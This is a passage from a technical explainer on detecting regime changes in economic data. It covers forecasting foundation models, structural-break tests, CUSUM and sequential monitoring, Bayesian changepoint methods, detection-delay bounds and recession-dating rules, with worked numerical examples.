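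In results that Chen and Wang compiled in July 2026, Chronos-2 had 47% lower error than an automatically chosen ARIMA model on GIFT-Eval, a collection of 97 forecasting tasks from many fields. Pretrained models seem to have a smaller advantage on economic series. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (Jerome and Simon, 2026) compared pretrained and classical methods on 30 datasets. On 16 of them, the best pretrained model won regardless of how much training data the classical methods had. On US macroeconomic data, a classical method was already ahead after training on 21 observations, but that comparison used a single artificial series made by averaging dozens of real ones.

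Backtests of these models can leak future information in two ways. The training data may include the series the model is later tested on, or closely related series, and developers don't always disclose what they used. For example, a model that has seen Canadian inflation for 2022 has learned something about American inflation in that year. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, add that even a model trained only on earlier periods may have learned from revised figures.

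### Training on artificial economies

Carriero and colleagues' model, MACROCAST, avoids both kinds of leakage. In the first stage, it was trained on about ten million artificial series and no real ones. Some have trends and cycles, while others have abrupt steps, isolated spikes, or a mean, persistence and volatility that switch between two regimes. The training data therefore included far more breaks than any real economy has had.

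The second stage adapts MACROCAST to economic data, separately for each month in which it makes a forecast. Carriero and colleagues take the data vintage from that month and fit several standard models to it, including vector autoregressions and a factor model. They then train MACROCAST on simulated data from these models and on reshuffled blocks of the vintage. With only one million parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2, it finishes this training in about nine minutes.

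The design still has a weakness, because the standard models in the second stage have fixed parameters and so mostly simulate regimes that the vintage already contains. A forecaster in early 2021 would have adapted MACROCAST to data that included the high inflation of the 1970s but came mostly from calmer years. The design can also reflect human hindsight, since the people who chose to include steps and regime switches knew about 2008 and 2020.

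In a backtest from August 1999 to December 2024, MACROCAST forecast 123 US series up to a year ahead, using only the data vintage available at each date. One month ahead, it had a lower RMSE than the benchmark, an autoregression with one lag, for 86% of the series. The typical gain was small, as the median ratio of its RMSE to the benchmark's was 0.971. The median ratio was 0.977 for Chronos-2, 0.979 for the factor model and 0.991 for a vector autoregression. At twelve months, the ratios for MACROCAST and Chronos-2 were still just below 1, while those for the other two models were above 1. Among the main indicators, MACROCAST improved most on the benchmark for employment, where its error was 25% lower at one month and 10% lower at twelve.

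Chronos-2 did much better than MACROCAST on housing, where their median ratios a year ahead were 0.762 and 0.921. Carriero and colleagues suggest that Chronos-2's broader training data may explain part of the gap. If those data included the American housing crash or closely related series, some of the advantage comes from memorization. The backtest can't show whether it does, for the same reason as with PaLM.

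MACROCAST's advantage over the autoregression was greatest around the 2001 recession and especially in the financial crisis of 2008–09, when it forecast employment, unemployment and the Federal Reserve's policy rate much more accurately. In the calm years of the mid-2000s and 2016–19, the autoregression was hard to beat. One would expect the opposite pattern from a model that works only while the economy is stable, and the result fits the idea that training on artificial breaks helps.

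MACROCAST did worse in later years. In 2022–23 its forecasts of the policy rate were much less accurate than those of the autoregression, a simple rule that tracked the Federal Reserve's increases at successive meetings well. It was also less accurate on unemployment in 2022–24. The results favour MACROCAST in two recessions but not in the one tightening cycle, and three episodes are too few to show which kinds of break it handles well. Carriero and colleagues also left out all forecasts for January to June 2020, so the results do not cover the sharpest break in the period.

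## How can a regime change be detected in data?

Almost every detection method compares two stretches of data and checks whether they differ by more than chance would explain. An analyst can do this once on a complete dataset or repeat it each time new data arrives. The method can compare a model's coefficients, its forecast errors, or its inputs alone.

### A break at a known date

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published a test for a change at a date the analyst chooses in advance. Boldea and Hall mention a typical use, a study of whether the Federal Reserve responded differently to the economy under different chairmen. The analyst fits the model three times: to the whole sample, to the part before the date and to the part after it. Each fit leaves a residual sum of squares (RSS), the total squared gap between outcomes and fitted values. With T observations and p coefficients, the test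 statistic is

F = [(RSS(all) − RSS(before) − RSS(after)) / p] / [(RSS(before) + RSS(after)) / (T − 2p)]

Two separate fits always leave smaller residuals than one, so the numerator is never negative. It is large when splitting the sample improves the fit a lot.

Suppose an analyst fits the simplest model, a constant average, to 120 months of inflation data. Inflation averages 2.0% in the first 60 months and 2.5% in the last 60, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point in each half. The example assumes for now that the months are independent. Fitting a separate average to each half leaves a combined RSS of 118. Fitting a single average of 2.25%, which is 0.25 points from each half's average, adds 120 · 0.25² = 7.5 to the RSS. So F is 7.5/(118/118) = 7.5. In a stable series, F exceeds about 3.8 only 5% of the time, so the analyst would conclude that the average has changed.

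This conclusion holds only if the analyst picked the date without looking at the data. If someone tests 1974 because they saw growth slow down that year and remembered the oil shock, they used the data to choose the date, and the 5% no longer applies. Boldea and Hall add that even when the date is chosen properly, a change at some other date can also produce a high F.

### A break at an unknown date

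If the date is unknown, the analyst can calculate F for every possible date and keep the largest value. Econometricians call this the sup-F test (from "supremum", the upper limit of a set). The search usually leaves out the first and last 15% of the sample, because a break there would leave too few observations for one of the two fits. In the example, that leaves 85 candidate months.

The largest of 85 values will often be high by luck. Neighbouring dates split the sample in nearly the same way, so the 85 values amount to far fewer independent tests, but an analyst who kept the threshold at 3.8 would still find a break in about 40% of stable series. Donald Andrews worked out the right thresholds in 1993. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, recalculated them with ten times as many simulations. For one coefficient and a search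 over the middle 70% of the sample, the 5% threshold is 8.68. If the largest F in the example is 7.5, it is no longer significant at that level, although it passes the 10% threshold of 7.12. Searching the middle 90% raises the 5% threshold to 9.71. The recalculation also corrected an error in the earlier thresholds for eight coefficients, which had produced false breaks 8.4% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

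These thresholds assume that the inputs are stable. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012), a set of lecture slides, gives an example with seven coefficients in which the statistic is 27, just above the 1% threshold of 26.72. Hansen also points out that a break in the mean or variance of the inputs changes the statistic's distribution even when no coefficient has changed. A covariate shift can therefore make the thresholds wrong for a test of concept shift. Changes in the size of shocks cause a similar problem and are common in economic data. Most US series became less volatile after 1984, and many became more volatile again in 2008.

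Boldea and Hall recommend calculating the threshold from the data at hand with a bootstrap, which has four steps:

1. Fit the model to the whole sample, as if there were no break, and keep the residuals.
2. Multiply each residual by a random number with mean zero and variance one, for example by flipping its sign at random.
3. Add the results back to the fitted values. This gives an artificial series with no break in the coefficients but with calm and volatile periods in the same places as the real one.
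4. Find the largest F for the artificial series, repeat the procedure 400 to 1,000 times, and use the value that only 5% of the artificial series exceed.

### Several breaks

A sample of sixty years may contain more than one break. The usual procedure for finding them comes from Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron. As Boldea and Hall describe it, the analyst first tests for no breaks against any number up to a maximum, usually five. If that test finds a break, the analyst fixes the best single date, searches each side of it for one more break, and tests whether the larger of the two results is significant. If it is, the analyst searches the three resulting stretches in the same way, and continues until no further break is significant. Each extra test adds to the risk of finding a false break, so Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% level for each of the five tests, which keeps the overall risk to at most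 5%.

The procedure assumes by default that all coefficients change together. To find out which ones changed, an analyst can hold the estimated break dates fixed and compare versions of the model that keep different coefficients constant, using a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Boldea and Hall note that researchers rarely do this.

The 15% rule applies here too, so in 240 quarters of data each regime must last at least 36 quarters, or nine years. An analyst who runs the test at the end of 2026 therefore can't find a break after 2017, including any during the pandemic or the inflation surge. Some newer methods, such as versions of the lasso that penalise every change in the coefficients, can find breaks near the end of the sample or close to one another.

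### Do the methods agree?

Reasonable methods often date regime changes in US data differently. *Inferring Change Points in Regression via Sample Weighting* (2026) looked for breaks in a model that forecasts industrial production from FRED-MD, a large monthly database, between January 1960 and May 2024. It found breaks in January 1982 and September 2008, whereas an earlier method had found them in February 1974 and May 2010. The paper calls the two sets of dates comparable, but the first breaks are eight years apart and the second are 20 months apart. It links its 1982 date to the Federal Reserve's change of policy under Paul Volcker in 1979, and says estimation bias may explain the gap. Its second date matches the month Lehman Brothers collapsed. But almost any date is close to some well-known event, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a date is right.

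The number of breaks detected varies even more. *Localizing Mean Shifts in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressive Models* (2026) applied two methods to the May 2026 vintage of FRED-MD. Its own method, which models how each month depends on the one before, detected seven changes in the average levels of the series, including one in June 2020 that came mainly from shifts in labour-market indicators, business inventories and the real money supply. Inspect, the strongest competing method in the paper's simulations, detected 162, or more than two a year. The likely reason is that the series are persistent, and a method that treats months as independent will mistake an ordinary run of high figures for a new level. The true number is unknown, but 162 lasting changes over this period is hard to believe.

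Multiple comparisons also cause trouble for Bayesian methods, which start with a prior probability for each possibility and update it with the data. *dsp* (2026), which documents a Bayesian software package, fitted a change-point model to monthly US inflation from January 1956 to January 2026. The change points it found include one around 1986, which the paper attributes to a large movement in oil prices, and one in early 2010, after the financial crisis. The model compares each month's change with a threshold separately. When the paper instead calculated a 95% band meant to hold for all 838 points in time at once, the band included zero everywhere. This makes both dates less certain, but the joint band is much more cautious, so the result doesn't prove that inflation never shifted.

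### Adding up forecast errors

A forecaster needs to know about a change while it is happening, not when the sample is complete. One approach is to look for unusually large forecast errors. If the usual errors have a standard deviation of 1, an alarm at 3 will catch a collapse like that of April 2020 but will usually miss a lasting shift of 1.5, because most individual errors will still be below 3. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control in factories, adds up the evidence from successive errors:

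S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is the latest forecast error (outcome minus forecast) divided by the standard deviation of past errors. At each step, the analyst subtracts an allowance k, so that the sum S tends to fall in a stable economy, and resets S to zero whenever it would become negative. S triggers an alarm when it reaches a chosen limit. In the university lecture *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) explains that the best k is half the shift the analyst most wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. With that choice, no other rule with the same rate of false alarms detects that shift faster on average.

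Take k = 0.5, a limit of 4 and these six months:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.2 | −0.6 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 4.1 |

The alarm comes in month 6, although no single error reached 3. The sum was last zero in month 2, so the estimated start of the change is month 3.

A lasting shift of 1.5 standard deviations adds 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 a month on average, so S reaches 4 in about 4 months. A shift of 0.75 adds only 0.25 a month and takes about 16 months. These figures ignore noise, but an approximation in Bourazas's lecture allows for it and gives average delays of 4.7 months for the larger shift and 13.3 for the smaller. The delay for the smaller shift is shorter than 16 months because the sum cannot fall below zero, so noise lowers it less than it raises it. In a stable economy, the same formula gives a false alarm about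 once in 338 months, or 28 years. Watching for falls as well as rises requires a second sum, which halves the average time between false alarms.

This suits the failure that follows a location shift. In the earlier example, true mean inflation rose from 2% to 6%, and the old autoregression's one-month forecasts were 0.8 points too low every month. If its usual errors have a standard deviation of 0.53 points, that is a shift of 1.5 standard deviations.

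The designed false-alarm rate holds only if the errors are independent. Bourazas describes a chart designed to give a false alarm every 200 periods. When each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the chart gives a false alarm every 38 periods. So z should be the error of a model that already accounts for persistence, not inflation itself. One-month forecasts are also better to monitor than year-ahead forecasts, because two year-ahead forecasts made a month apart share eleven months of surprises, which makes their errors strongly correlated even when nothing has changed.

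An alarm can mean that the errors have become more variable, even if their average has not moved. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles and their average stays at zero, Bourazas's chart gives an alarm after about 15 periods instead of 200.

### Why repeated ordinary tests give false alarms

After the Bank of Japan adopted a 2% inflation target in January 2013, economists wanted to know whether inflation was really starting to rise. Rerunning a standard break test each month until it gave a significant result would have raised the risk of a false positive, because a 5% test has a 5% chance of one each time the analyst runs it. In the simplest case, testing whether independent readings average zero, running the test after each of the first ten readings gives a 19% chance of at least one false positive. After 100 readings, the chance is about 37%.

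When an ordinary 5% test is repeated as new data arrive, the probability of a false alarm keeps rising towards 100%. *Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, White and Stinchcombe, 1996) traced this to the law of the iterated logarithm. The sum of n independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 typically has a size of about √n, and the test raises an alarm when that size exceeds 1.96·√n. According to the law, the sum repeatedly comes close to √(2n · ln ln n). Since ln ln n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the sum eventually crosses 1.96·√n, or any other fixed multiple of √n, even if the economy never changes.

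Chu and colleagues replaced the fixed multiple with a boundary that widens fast enough to keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5%, however long monitoring lasts. They did this for two statistics: the running sum of errors, and the distance between newly estimated coefficients and those from the training period. After m stable periods of training, one such boundary for the sum of the next n errors is

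√[(m + n) · (7.78 + ln((m + n)/m))]

With ten years of monthly training data (m = 120), the boundary is at 32 after a year of monitoring, whereas an ordinary test would use 6.8. The higher boundary protects against false alarms but delays detection. A shift of 1.5 standard deviations that begins when monitoring starts takes about 23 months to detect on average, compared with under five for Page's CUSUM.

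*Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes* (2025) distinguishes statistical process control, which includes Page's chart, from sequential testing, the approach of Chu and colleagues. Page's chart will eventually give a false alarm, and the analyst chooses how often this happens on average. In a sequential test, 95% of stable series never produce a false alarm. A central bank may prefer Page's chart if it can investigate an alarm in an afternoon, or a sequential test if it would rebuild its main model after each alarm.

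A plain sum includes all the errors since monitoring began, so if the change comes late, the sum already contains years of irrelevant noise and the boundary has widened. In the example, after a shift five years into monitoring, the sum takes about 28 months to cross the boundary instead of 23. Analysts can reduce this problem by combining Page's resets with a controlled overall false-alarm rate. *Asymptotic Distribution of the Delay Time in Page's Sequential Procedure* (2013) studied this combination and showed that its delay depends less on the timing and size of the change than the plain sum's does. With any design, an alarm h periods after a change can use only h observations from the new regime, as *TWIN* (2025), a paper on monitoring with two windows of data, states.

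### Probabilities of known regimes

The tests so far end in an alarm or no alarm. The regime-switching model that appeared earlier with US recessions gives a probability instead. Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, sets out the calculation, usually called the Hamilton filter. Suppose that the economy has a low-inflation and a high-inflation regime, and let p be the current probability of high inflation. Low inflation lasts into the next month with probability 0.98 and high inflation with probability 0.95. Before the next figure arrives, the probability of high inflation in that month is

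q = 0.95·p + 0.02·(1 − p)

When the figure arrives, the analyst calculates how likely it was under each regime. If it was L times as likely under high inflation, the new probability is

p = L·q / (L·q + 1 − q)

For example, if inflation averages 2% in one regime and 6% in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point in each, a reading just above 4.5% gives L = 8.

If p starts at 2% and two such readings arrive in a row, q before the first is 0.95·0.02 + 0.02·0.98 = 3.9%. The first reading raises p to 8·0.0386/(8·0.0386 + 0.9614), or 24%. This makes q 25% for the following month, and the second reading raises p to 72%. A third would raise it to 95%. But if the second reading were instead eight times as likely under low inflation, p would fall back to 4%. One odd figure therefore moves p only moderately, but several in a row raise it quickly, and the analyst doesn't have to decide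 how many are enough.

The numbers 0.98 and 0.95, the regime averages and the size of the noise must be estimated from past data. Each step of the filter also gives the probability of the new figure under the model, and the analyst uses these probabilities to choose the parameters that make the whole sequence of past figures as probable as possible. Few economies have changed regime often enough to estimate the switching probabilities precisely, and Hamilton notes that most applications allow only two or three regimes for the same reason. Testing whether there is more than one regime is difficult, because if there is only one, the probability of leaving it has no meaning and the usual test thresholds are not valid. Andrews's test has the same problem with the unknown break date.

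Published charts of regime probabilities can make the method appear to detect changes sooner than it does. Many show smoothed probabilities, which use the whole sample, including later months, to estimate the regime in each month. A forecaster at the time would have had only the filtered probabilities calculated above.

Even when the sample includes the 1970s, the filter responds only after it receives data from the new regime. Stevanović found that its estimated probability of high inflation was still negligible when the 2021 surge began.

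### Probabilities of an unknown regime

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, removed the need to describe the new regime in advance. Their method tracks the run length r, the number of observations since the last change. At each date, r either grows by one or drops to zero. The method keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates all of them with each new figure x(t):

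P(r(t), data to t) = Σ P(r(t) | r(t−1)) · P(x(t) | r(t−1), data in that run) · P(r(t−1), data to t−1)

The sum is over all values of r(t−1). Reading each term from right to left, we take the weight that a run length had last month, multiply it by how well the data in that run predicted the new figure, and split the result. If changes come every λ months on average, a share 1/λ goes to r = 0 and the rest to r(t−1) + 1. Dividing each weight by their total turns the weights into probabilities.

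Suppose inflation has been around 2% for many years, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and λ is 100 months. The analyst knows little about what a new regime would look like, so assumes its average would be around 2%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A reading of 5% is then 18 times as likely under a new regime as under the old one. But because a change in any given month is improbable, the reading raises the probability that one has just occurred to only 15%. If the next reading is also 5%, the probability that a new regime began with the first is 90%. If the next reading is 2% instead, the probability that the old regime has continued rises back to 97%.

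With a constant λ, the probability of r = 0 is always exactly 1/λ, because every run length passes the same share of its weight to r = 0. This probability does not spike when the regime changes, so an analyst should watch the total probability of short runs instead.

Adams and MacKay applied the method to daily returns on the Dow Jones share index from July 1972 to June 1975. They assumed an average return of zero and let the variance change, with λ set to 250 trading days, or about a year. Their chart of run-length probabilities marks three events: the first convictions in the Watergate affair, the start of the OPEC oil embargo and President Nixon's resignation. The example illustrates the method, but they did not count false alarms or measure detection delays.

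The example also assumes normally distributed noise, which makes the method very sensitive to outliers. If a single reading of 10% follows years at 2%, it is eight standard deviations from the old regime's average, so that regime becomes practically impossible. When inflation returns to 2% the month after, the method detects a second change and starts learning about 2% inflation from scratch. Assuming noise with fatter tails reduces the problem, and the change-point model in *dsp* allows for both outliers and changing volatility. Unlike Hamilton's filter, the method still cannot recognise an old regime that comes back, because Adams and MacKay assume that each regime's parameters are independent of those before.

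### Windows of errors

Machine-learning engineers often monitor streams with thousands of observations a day, and their detectors make fewer assumptions about the data. A common one is ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing. It keeps a window of recent errors, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For a forecast of whether inflation will rise, 1 can stand for a wrong direction and 0 for a right one. After each new error, ADWIN considers the possible ways of cutting the window into an older part with n(0) errors and a newer part with n(1). If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it drops the older part, and the window grows again from there. In the simplest version, the threshold is

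ε = √[ln(4n/δ) / (2m)], where n = n(0) + n(1) and 1/m = 1/n(0) + 1/n(1)

and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. The threshold is high when either part is short. Dividing δ by n allows for the many possible cuts, for the same reason that Andrews's thresholds exceed Chow's.

ADWIN's guarantee holds for almost any distribution of errors, but it usually requires more observations than monthly data provide. Suppose a model got the direction wrong in 20% of 96 months and then starts getting it wrong half the time. With δ at 0.05, ADWIN's threshold 24 months after the change is 0.49, well above the 0.30 difference in error rates. ADWIN needs about 126 months, more than ten years, to detect the change. Daily forecasts would provide 126 observations in half a year.

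### Tests on inputs

All the monitors described so far need outcome data when they track a model's accuracy. The first evidence about a year-ahead inflation forecast made today will arrive in about thirteen months. A test on the model's inputs can begin as soon as the inputs are available.

One flexible way is to train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. The analyst labels each set of inputs from the training period 0 and each recent one 1, trains the classifier on part of this pool, and tests it on the rest. If the pool contains equal numbers of both and the distribution of inputs has not changed, the classifier will be right about half the time. If it labels 62 of 100 held-out cases correctly, chance is an unlikely explanation, because random guesses do that well only about 1% of the time. Ben-David and colleagues used the same method to estimate the divergence between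 two sets of data. The input variables that the classifier relies on most may also indicate what has changed.

A classifier can often tell two periods of economic data apart even when no regime change has occurred. Prices and GDP grow, so it can separate two decades by their levels alone, and the analyst should use growth rates instead. Adjacent months also resemble each other. If the analyst holds out months at random, the classifier can assign March 2023 to the correct period because its training data include February and April. Holding out whole blocks of consecutive months reduces this problem, but leaves fewer independent cases than months.

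As in the earlier case of reversed outcomes, a test on inputs can miss a concept shift entirely. A test on errors responds to the loss of accuracy itself, but the choice of error matters. In the earlier example where the slope on a predictor flips from 0.5 to −0.5, the errors still average zero, so a CUSUM of errors isn't suited to finding the change. Squared errors reveal it much better. With a noise variance of 1, the average squared error rises from 1 to 5. Bourazas's formula for monitoring variance then gives an allowance of about 2:

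S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t)² − 2)

This sum tends to fall by 1 a month before the flip and to rise by 3 a month after it. The table shows how three monitors would respond to four kinds of change.

| Change | Classifier on inputs | CUSUM of errors | CUSUM of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy rate leaves its old range, model still correct | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Mean inflation rises from 2% to 6% | Alarm, once past inflation (an input) has risen | Alarm | Alarm |
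| Slope on a predictor flips, inputs look ordinary | No alarm | Slow alarm that suggests the wrong cause | Alarm |
| Shocks become larger, coefficients unchanged | Alarm if past outcomes are among the inputs | Alarm that suggests the wrong cause | Alarm |

"No alarm" here means none beyond the usual false alarms. An analyst who runs all three can narrow down the cause before deciding whether to refit the model. An alarm from the inputs alone is a reason to check how the model extrapolates, but not yet evidence that its coefficients are wrong. An alarm from squared errors alone could come from a changed slope or from larger shocks. The analyst can tell these apart by checking whether the errors are now correlated with any of the inputs. After the slope flips, the error is −x plus noise, so the correlation is strong, whereas larger shocks alone would leave it near zero.

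## How soon can a regime change be recognised?

Lowering a monitor's alarm limit makes it faster but causes more false alarms. For example, lowering the limit of the earlier CUSUM from 4 to 2 cuts its average delay for a shift of 1.5 standard deviations from 4.7 months to 2.7, but also cuts the average time between false alarms from 338 months to 39. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, write that the wish for speed often makes people "trigger-happy", while trying too hard to avoid false alarms leads to long delays.

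### Lorden's bound

The mathematician Gary Lorden worked out the best available exchange between the two. In *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971), he fixed the average time between false alarms, γ, and asked how short the worst-case delay could be. The worst case here is the average delay when the change comes at the least favourable date, after the least favourable run of data. If false alarms are rare, the answer is roughly

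delay ≈ ln(γ) / I

I is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new regime and the old, which measures how much information each observation carries about the change:

I = average, in the new regime, of ln[P(observation | new regime) / P(observation | old regime)]

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the bound to errors in language models' text, explains it in terms of evidence. Each observation after the change adds I units of evidence on average, and an analyst who wants only one false alarm per γ observations must collect ln(γ) units before raising the alarm.

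Suppose forecast errors are independent and normally distributed, and their mean shifts by δ standard deviations. The log ratio for an error z is then δz − δ²/2. After the shift, z averages δ, so I = δ²/2. With monthly data and one false alarm every ten years, γ is 120 and ln(γ) is 4.79. A shift of one standard deviation has I = 0.5 and takes about 9.6 months to detect, while a shift of two has I = 2 and takes about 2.4 months. With quarterly data and the same false alarm rate, γ is 40, ln(γ) is 3.69, and a shift of one standard deviation takes about 7.4 quarters, or 22 months, to detect.

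These are approximations, and they are poor for small shifts. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) computed the lowest worst-case delays numerically. The table compares these delays with the formula's.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Formula, one false alarm per 100 observations | Computed | Formula, one per 10,000 | Computed |
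|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 921 | 56 | 1,842 | 605 |
| 0.5 | 37 | 14.4 | 74 | 48.6 |
| 1.0 | 9.2 | 5.9 | 18.4 | 14.8 |

The formula overestimates the delay because the analyst needs fewer than ln(γ) units of evidence. For a shift of one standard deviation and one false alarm per 100 observations, the right limit is about 2.9 units instead of 4.6. Extending the computed results to the two examples gives delays of about 6 months instead of 9.6, and a little over 4 quarters instead of 7.4.

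For a shift of one standard deviation, making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds about nine observations to the detection delay. Halving the size of the shift adds nearly as many. An analyst can therefore make false alarms much rarer with a fairly small increase in delay, but can do little about a small shift except wait.

The monthly and quarterly examples describe different events, though. If noise is independent from month to month, a change of one standard deviation of monthly noise equals 1.7 standard deviations of a quarterly average, and the formula gives a detection time of about 2.5 quarters. Detection with quarterly data is slow mainly when the change is small relative to quarterly noise.

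Persistence makes shifts harder to detect than they look on a chart. In the earlier autoregression, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.53 points, while inflation itself has a standard deviation of 0.88, so a rise in its mean from 2% to 6% looks like a shift of 4.5 standard deviations. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) shows that if only the intercept changes, the problem is equivalent to detecting a shift the size of the intercept change in independent data. Here that is the earlier shift of 1.5 standard deviations, for which the formula gives 4.3 months.

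All this assumes that the analyst knows both distributions exactly. Halme and Koivunen (2026) point out in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that people who monitor real systems usually don't know what the data will look like after the change.

### Late, revised and scarce data

The bound is measured in observations, but an analyst has to wait for each one to be published. For US GDP this adds about a month, so even the best rule in the quarterly example would take over a year to detect the change.

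The official dates of US recessions come later still. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat, 2025, revised October 2026) lists the six recessions that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) has announced since it set up a dating committee in 1978. The announcements came 3 to 11 months after the recession began, and 6.3 months on average. The committee waits so that it won't have to change its dates afterwards.

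Statistical models haven't reliably been faster than the NBER. The deepest recession in decades began in January 2008, yet on 20 August that year a well-known model based on interest rates put the probability of a recession at 0.1%. The GDP-based model that Chauvet and Hamilton had tested on old data vintages signalled the recession in January 2009, a month after the NBER did.

Early GDP figures can miss a recession that later revisions reveal. Michaillat cites Hamilton's finding that the figures available in January 2002 gave no clear sign of one. By the end of that year, the revised figures showed GDP falling in three successive quarters of 2001. Testing a monitor on the revised series would therefore leak information that was not available at the time.

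Because data are scarce, a detector can fit every past recession and still be unreliable. In *Recession Detection Using Classifiers on the Anticipation-Precision Frontier*, Michaillat (2025) built hundreds of millions of rules from unemployment and job vacancies and kept those that identified all 15 recessions between 1929 and 2021 without a false alarm. The selected rules gave a 64% probability that the US was in recession in September 2025. Another version of the paper, *Early and Accurate Recession Detection Using Classifiers on the Anticipation-Precision Frontier*, gave 71% for May 2025. When he selected rules using data only up to 2004, 1984 or 1964, the probability was 58%, 83% or 25%, respectively. The NBER has dated no recession in 2025.

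The newer study chooses rules by how well the selection method would have worked on later, unseen recessions. When the algorithm was simulated using only earlier data at each date, it detected recessions with certainty 4.8 months after onset on average. The rule it now selects, using all the data up to 2025, would have taken only 2.8 months for the same recessions. The two-month difference is a fair estimate of how much hindsight improves a detector's apparent speed, though the simulation also benefits from hindsight because Michaillat knew the history when he designed the method.

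### Outlier or break?

A CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 4 gives an alarm after a single error of 4.5 standard deviations. That error could be an outlier or the start of a new regime, and the analyst needs at least one more observation to tell which.

Suppose four out of five such errors in the past were outliers, and a true break would shift later errors by 3 standard deviations. If the next error is also 3 standard deviations, it is e^4.5, or about 90, times as likely under a break as under the old regime, so the odds of a break rise from 1:4 to about 22:1. For large changes, guarding against outliers may therefore require waiting for only one more observation, which takes a month for inflation but a quarter for GDP.

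A simple precaution is to cap each error at 2 standard deviations before adding it to the sum. No single reading can then add more than 1.5, and the alarm needs at least three large errors. The cap works badly for a disturbance that lasts several months and then goes away. In the spring of 2020, the disruption was obvious without a detector, and a faster alarm would not have shown whether the old relations would return.

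### Changed inputs and harmful changes

The size of a change in a model's inputs doesn't reliably show how much it will harm the forecasts. Suppose online shopping rises from 12% to 16% of retail sales, and an inflation model multiplies that share by 0.02. A classifier might separate the old months from the new ones almost perfectly, but the change moves the forecast by only 0.08 percentage points. Even if the model is entirely wrong about online shopping, the harm is small. A shift in an important input can also be harmless if the fitted relation still holds at the new values.

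The opposite case, in which the inputs look familiar but the outcome is unusual, is more worrying. Bloomberg Law's *US Recession Risk Is Receding as We Move Into 2026* (2025) reports that the yield curve, which had correctly predicted every US downturn since the 1970s, inverted in 2022. (The curve inverts when short-term interest rates exceed long-term ones.) In 2024, a rise in unemployment triggered the Sahm rule, another recession indicator. No recession followed either signal. A model trained on earlier decades would already have had inverted curves in its training data, so a check for unfamiliar inputs could easily have passed this one as normal. One or two failures don't prove that the relation between these signals and recessions has changed for good, but no test on inputs alone could have shown that it might have changed.

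### What faster data and text can add

More frequent data don't necessarily carry more information. Suppose a month's figure is the average of four weekly readings with independent noise. A shift of one standard deviation in the monthly figure is then half a standard deviation in each weekly reading. Each week has I = 0.125, and four weeks add up to 0.5, the same as the monthly figure. Weekly data still help because they are published earlier and allow a detector to raise the alarm in the middle of a month.

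A second indicator adds less information the more closely it duplicates the first. If two independent series both shift by one standard deviation, I doubles and the formula's delay for monthly data falls from 9.6 to 4.8 months. If their noise has a correlation of 0.8, as might happen with two measures of industrial activity, the delay falls only to 8.6 months.

*Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (Sikand and Zhang, 2026) applies Michaillat's earlier method to first-release GDP. Its selected rules signal recessions 3.04 months after onset on average, against 1.2 months for Michaillat's rules, which use monthly labour-market data. The true advantage of labour data may be nearer one month than two, because the periods differ and both studies chose their rules knowing when the recessions occurred. The GDP average covers 1947–2021, while Michaillat's covers recessions since 1979 and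 rises to 2.1 months for those since 1929. The labour-market rules also gave false alarms in 2022–2025, while the GDP rules put the probability of recession at essentially zero throughout that period.

In Michaillat's newer simulation, which is the fairer test, the algorithm gave its first warning of each of the six recessions before the NBER announced it, by 5.2 months on average. It also gave one false alarm, during the labour-market slowdown of 2023–24.

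Text can provide new information before the statistics do, as GPT-5's upward revision of its March 2026 inflation nowcast suggests. But one good revision to one month's figure is little evidence of how soon text would reveal a lasting change.

### The AI investment boom

Economists are now trying to judge a possible regime change while it is under way. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), examines how the AI boom affects the signals used to set interest rates. Spending on data centres, chips and related infrastructure has reached around 1% of GDP in the most exposed economies, which raises demand now. AI may also raise productivity, and so the amount an economy can produce without inflation, but the size and timing of that effect are uncertain.

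A temporary investment boom and an increase in productive capacity both raise GDP. A central bank may need higher rates to contain inflation if growth is strong because of the boom, but may not if productive capacity has grown. GDP growth would be similar in either case, so in Lorden's terms it carries little information about which is happening. Inflation should distinguish them better, but Aldasoro and colleagues expect that AI could raise it first and lower it later, and energy prices and trade tensions are also affecting it.

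Aldasoro and colleagues also warn that the boom may alter the natural rates of interest and unemployment, the levels consistent with stable inflation. Central banks can't observe these rates and have to estimate them from past economic relationships. A bank that overestimates the gain in supply, or underestimates demand, will keep policy too loose, and the reverse mistake will make it too tight. They suggest adjusting policy gradually as data arrive.

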